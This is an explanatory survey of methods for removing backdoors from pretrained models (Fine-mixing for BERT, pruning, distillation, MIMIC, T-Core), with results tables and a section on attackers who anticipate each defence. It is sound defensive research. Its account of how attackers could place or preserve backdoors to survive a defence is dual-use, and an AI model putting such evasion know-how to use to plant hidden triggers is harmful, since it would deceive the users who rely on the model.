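Zhang and colleagues designed Fine-mixing for someone who downloads a finished BERT classifier, has a few dozen clean examples of the same task, and can get BERT itself from its official source. The user first combines the two sets of weights:

w_mix = (1 − m) ∘ w_pre + m ∘ w_B

where w_pre holds the official weights, w_B the suspect ones, and m is a list of zeros and ones. A one keeps the suspect weight and a zero restores the official one. The user sets the share of ones, ρ, and chooses their positions at random.

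For example, five weights might have official values of (0.20, −0.50, 0.10, 0.40, −0.30) and suspect values of (0.25, −0.48, 0.60, 0.38, −0.10). If ρ is 0.4, two of the five, chosen at random, keep their suspect values. If those are the second and fifth, the mixture is (0.20, −0.48, 0.10, 0.40, −0.10). The third weight, which had changed the most, returns to its official value.

On average, mixing shrinks the attacker's total change to a fraction ρ of its original size. This weakens both the backdoor and the classifier's knowledge of its task, so the user then fine-tunes the mixture on the clean examples, which restores only the task knowledge. On film reviews, mixing alone at a ρ of about 0.3 disabled the backdoor but ruined accuracy. With fine-tuning, the best ρ was near 0.2, so about four-fifths of the weights came from the official model.

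Fine-tuning seldom changes the embedding of a rare trigger word, so Zhang and colleagues also restore the official embeddings of the 200 words whose embeddings changed most relative to the words' frequency. The single-embedding attack on film reviews still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 44.6% without this repair and 14.3% with it.

The table gives averages over seven attacks, with 64 clean examples. Each cell shows the ASR and then clean accuracy.

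| Task | Suspect classifier | Fine-tuned on 64 examples | Fine-mixing | Official BERT trained on 64 examples (accuracy only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 100%, 91.7% | 100%, 91.4% | 16.6%, 89.5% | 76.1% |
| IMDb film reviews | 100%, 93.3% | 100%, 92.6% | 17.9%, 91.6% | 69.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 100%, 95.5% | 100%, 94.7% | 12.0%, 93.6% | 82.6% |

A user might still want the suspect model because the attacker trained it on the full dataset, and Fine-mixing keeps most of that benefit (last column). Some of the remaining ASR is probably ordinary error, since a film-review classifier with 89.5% accuracy gets about one review in ten wrong anyway.

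Removal clearly failed in one case, which doesn't show in the averages. On IMDb, a rare-word backdoor still worked 66.2% of the time when the attacker had trained the classifier with it from the start, instead of adding it to a clean classifier that already worked.

Fine-mixing also worked less well on harder tasks. In one, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. A backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence still had an attack success rate of 86.0% after Fine-mixing with 64 examples, and 21.9% with 512. With 512 examples, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 80.3%, while official BERT trained on the same examples reached 75.2%. Many users would accept official BERT's five-point lower accuracy to avoid the suspect model.

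Choosing ρ is also harder in practice than in the experiments. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR, so they have to choose ρ by accuracy, keeping few of the suspect weights at first and more until the classifier is good enough. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on full validation sets, but with only 64 examples, an estimate near 90% could be off by seven or eight points in either direction.

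Fine-purifying, a method from 2023, follows the same plan, but it restores the official values of weights that changed abnormally during the attacker's fine-tuning, rather than of weights chosen at random.

Model merging weakens a backdoor by averaging the model's weights with those of other models, so it doesn't require the official weights. If a user averages one backdoored classifier with three clean ones, only a quarter of the attacker's change to the weights remains. The models normally have to be fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because averaging unrelated networks usually produces one that doesn't work.

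### When the original is the suspect

These methods all fail if the backdoor is in the shared pretrained model. If a company fine-tunes a poisoned encoder and then mixes its classifier with the published weights at a ρ of 0.2, four-fifths of the mixture comes from the attacker's weights. Merging has the same problem, because four classifiers built on one poisoned encoder may all contain the same backdoor, and averaging them would preserve it.

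Trusting the official weights is reasonable when the suspect is somebody's modified copy of BERT, but not when the attacker is the official source.

Even for a modified copy, mixing is only worthwhile if the copy has learned something the official model lacks, such as a task or a specialised vocabulary. The published NeuBA and POR models have no advantage over ordinary BERT for users, so the simplest remedy is to download BERT instead.

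### Pruning an encoder

Without a trusted original, the user has to separate the backdoor from the useful abilities within the suspect model. The user can prune neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since these may serve the backdoor, and then fine-tune the rest.

In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han and colleagues tested pruning plus fine-tuning on BadEncoder models with 2,000 clean images, or 4% of the pretraining data. Across six encoder-task combinations, average ASR fell from 97.7% to 21.0%, and accuracy from 76.3% to 69.6%. Fine-tuning alone brought both slightly lower, ASR to 17.5% and accuracy to 68.2%. On house numbers, one encoder's ASR was 63.4% after pruning and fine-tuning but 33.8% after fine-tuning alone. The quiet neurons evidently don't overlap enough with the backdoor's neurons for pruning to add much.

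Pruning was even less effective on BERT. When Zhang and colleagues required the classifier to stay nearly as accurate as before, the average attack success rate was still between 99.7% and 100% on all three review tasks after pruning and fine-tuning on 64 examples.

### Distillation into a new encoder

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. To remove a backdoor, the user makes the suspect model the teacher and keeps only the student. The user needs clean images but no labels, because the student learns from the teacher's internal signals and output vectors.

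In their 2024 study of distillation, Han and colleagues compared three students: a copy of the suspect encoder, a network with random weights, and a "warmed-up" network first trained from scratch on the clean images. They had 5% of the pretraining images and fine-tuned the teacher on them before distillation. The table gives the ASR of classifiers built on each encoder. The clean control comes from the original BadEncoder experiments by Jia and colleagues.

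| Encoder | Traffic signs | House numbers | STL10 | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect, untreated | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 75.9% |
| Student copied from the suspect | 6.4% | 51.7% | 24.4% | 69.5% |
| Student with random weights | 5.6% | 35.0% | 11.9% | 70.2% |
| Warmed-up student | 5.1% | 28.5% | 12.2% | 68.8% |
| Clean control | 2.8% | 37.5% | 10.4% | |

Distillation may have removed nearly all of this backdoor, since the two new students ended up close to the clean control. The result on house numbers looks like a failure only because the target digit is so common. Distillation also lowered accuracy by about six or seven points.

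Much of the reduction came from fine-tuning the teacher, which had already cut the average attack success rate to 21.6%. Distillation into a warmed-up student lowered it to 15.3%. The case for warming up the student is less clear. Han and colleagues base their recommendation on averages over four kinds of teacher, some of which were poor, and with the fine-tuned teacher, a student with random weights was slightly more accurate than a warmed-up one.

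The result also depends on what the student imitates. The most successful loss compares attention maps, which show where in the image a layer responds most. At each position, the method raises the size of each channel's signal to a power and adds the results. If two channels give signals of 3 and 4 at one position and 1 and 0 at another, squaring and adding gives 25 and 1. The method then scales the map to length 1, here about (0.999, 0.040), so that only the relative sizes matter. This loss cut the average ASR from 80.6% to 12.1% across BadEncoder and BASSL, an attack that poisons the pretraining images.

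### How a student can inherit a backdoor from clean images

If the student starts as a copy of the suspect, clean images provide little training signal to change the weights that respond to the trigger. The backdoor is inactive on those images, so the student can match the teacher on all of them and still keep the backdoor. This explains the higher ASR for copied students.

A student that starts with random weights can still acquire a backdoor from the suspect model. In Han and colleagues' mutual-information study, a new student that learned mainly from the untreated suspect's output vectors had an attack success rate of 69.0% on traffic signs. This could happen without any image in the clean set containing the trigger. Perhaps some ordinary pictures have bright patches that partly resemble the white square used as the trigger, and the suspect moves their vectors slightly towards the target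 class. A student that copies those vectors closely could then learn the same association.

A backdoor that shares features with a real class should be the hardest to remove by distillation. The attack success rate of BLTO, which optimises its trigger together with the encoder's representation, fell only from 52.5% to 41.0% after distillation. The rates for two other recent attacks, CTRL and DRUPE, fell to 9.7% and 11.4%. TransTroj also chooses a trigger that already resembles the target class, so distillation might be less effective against it as well.

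### Weighting layers by mutual information

The same mutual-information study, posted a few months after the distillation study, proposes MIMIC. It trains a student with random initial weights on three losses: one for matching the teacher's output vectors, one for recognising altered copies of the same image, and one for matching attention maps layer by layer. The new part is how MIMIC weights each layer.

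Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Z) is what remains once Z is known. If Z cuts the uncertainty from 3 bits to 1, the mutual information is 2 bits. MIMIC estimates this quantity between each layer's output and the encoder's final vector on clean images, then gives layer l the weight

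β_l = α₀ + α₁ (I_l − mean(I)) / std(I)

If three layers have values of 1, 2 and 3 bits, then setting α₀ = 1 and α₁ = 0.5 gives them weights of about 0.39, 1 and 1.61. The student therefore imitates the last layer most closely.

Han and colleagues justify this with a theorem that mutual information with the final vector never falls from one layer to the next. The theorem holds for any network in which each layer uses only the previous layer's output, with or without a backdoor, so it can't show where the harmless knowledge is. They also observe that mutual information stays near zero in every layer when the images contain the trigger. But a successful backdoor gives all those images nearly the same final vector, which leaves almost no uncertainty to reduce, so the low values don't show that the deep layers are free of the backdoor.

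The measured results are better than the theory. With 2,000 clean images, MIMIC cut BadEncoder's average ASR from 97.7% to 8.1%, and average accuracy rose from 76.3% to 76.8%. The average rose because accuracy improved by about seven points on house numbers, but accuracy fell by two to four points on the other four combinations. The method still worked when a quarter of the supposedly clean images contained the trigger.

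The study is less informative about how MIMIC affects encoders that never had a backdoor, which matters because most suspected encoders are probably clean. The three accuracies it reports for treated clean encoders match those for treated backdoored ones to two decimal places. The team may have entered the same results twice.

MIMIC also takes more computation than fine-tuning, because the user has to train a new encoder and a small network for each layer to estimate the mutual information.

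### When the user's data may be poisoned too

All of these encoder methods start with clean images. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who can't be sure whether the encoder, the labelled data or both contain a backdoor. If both do, the triggers could be the same or different.

Channel-wise Lipschitz Pruning, an earlier method that needs no data, removes channels whose weights could amplify a change in the input unusually strongly. It sets each layer's limit at the average amplification plus a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues tried multipliers from 0 to 10, and none combined a low attack success rate with high accuracy. In a backdoored encoder, the channels that could amplify changes most weren't reliably the ones that responded to the trigger.

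The T-Core method first looks for a few images that are unlikely to be poisoned. In each class, it groups images by their internal vectors at several layers and keeps those that fall in the largest group at each one. It then ranks the images by how consistent their nearest neighbours are from layer to layer and selects the top 1%. In 212 of 225 tests, this selection contained no poisoned image.

Next, T-Core trains a classifier on the remaining data while giving the trusted images wrong labels. The wrong labels impair the classifier's ordinary recognition but leave the link between trigger and label largely intact. The images it now gets most wrong are therefore probably clean, so T-Core adds them to the trusted set.

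In the third step, T-Core examines the encoder. It first worsens the encoder's performance by changing only the normalisation layers, which hold less than 1% of the weights. It then learns which channels help most to restore accuracy on the trusted images. It keeps about 90% of the channels and resets the rest to random values. Finally, it trains the reset channels and a new head on the trusted images, gradually adding more images until it has used 90% of the data.

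The attack success rate ended below 10% whether the backdoor was in the encoder, in the data, or in both with the same trigger. Accuracy usually rose, though it often fell on STL10, which has few labelled images.

T-Core's accuracy is much higher than distillation's mostly because it retrains a tenth of the encoder on the user's task. In one test on traffic signs, a BadEncoder model reached 68.1% accuracy after distillation and 90.1% after T-Core's channel filtering and retraining. Removing the untrusted channels and training only a head gave 63.7%. The ASR was below 2% in all three cases, so both methods removed the backdoor.

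T-Core assumes that clean images outnumber poisoned ones in every class. In its main tests, 20% of the target class was poisoned. An attacker who supplied most of a class could make the first step work against the user, because the largest group would then be poisoned.

### Attackers who expect the treatment

An attacker who knows which weights a user will keep can put the backdoor in them. Zhang and colleagues compared random mixing with a variant of Fine-mixing that keeps the weights that moved furthest (the third and fifth in the five-weight example). Against the attack that penalises changes to the trigger's embedding, the variant left an ASR of 59.5% on film reviews and 60.2% on question answering, while random mixing left 21.9% and 32.5%.

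This attack targeted the embedding repair, not the random mixing. A better-prepared attacker could mix the weights at random during poisoning and train the backdoor to work afterwards, much as attackers who plant dormant backdoors simulate a user's fine-tuning. The attacker would not know the exact positions in advance, but could prepare for typical ones.

MIMIC's test against an attacker who knows about the defense is also limited. The attacker trained the encoder to make triggered and clean images similar in mutual information, which left the attack with a success rate of only 33.3% before MIMIC was applied. MIMIC reduced that to 11.9%. A stronger attack might evade MIMIC in some other way.

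A cleaned model may also regain its backdoor. Min and colleagues' cleaned image models did so after a little retraining, apparently because their weights were still close to the backdoored ones. If so, a student model that starts from random weights should relearn the backdoor less easily than a lightly fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model.

If a backdoor is dormant because one part of the suspect model cancels it in another, pruning or random mixing could upset that balance and switch the backdoor on. A new student model would be less likely to inherit such a backdoor, because it imitates the suspect's behavior on clean images and doesn't copy its weights. With either approach, the resulting model needs a new scan.

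### Models that write text

These methods are harder to apply to large language models. The image experiments mostly used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, so a few thousand pictures and a teacher are enough to train a usable replacement. A similarly small sample would do little to rebuild a model with billions of weights. Fine-mixing needs much less training, but it only helps if the user trusts the base model.

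In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, training a model against a known backdoor also weakened other backdoors. This method doesn't require a trusted base model, but the user must already know one backdoor, and a weakened backdoor may still work often enough to be dangerous.

In the table, the figures for pruning, distillation and MIMIC are averages for BadEncoder. The Fine-mixing rows use 64 clean examples.

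| Method | What the user needs | Tested on | ASR left | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-mixing, reviews | Official weights and a little clean data | BERT classifiers | 12.0% to 17.9% on average | About 2 points |
| Fine-mixing, sentence pairs | The same | BERT classifiers | 15.4% to 88.7%, depending on the attack | 6 to 10 points |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 2,000 clean images | ResNet-18 encoders | 21.0% | 6.7 points |
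| Distillation into a warmed-up student | 5% of the pretraining images, clean | ResNet-18 encoders | 15.3% | 7.1 points |
| MIMIC | 2,000 clean images | ResNet-18 encoders | 8.1% | None on average, 2 to 4 points on most tasks |
| T-Core | Labelled data in which most of each class is clean | ResNet-18 encoders | Below 10% | Usually none, some on STL10 |
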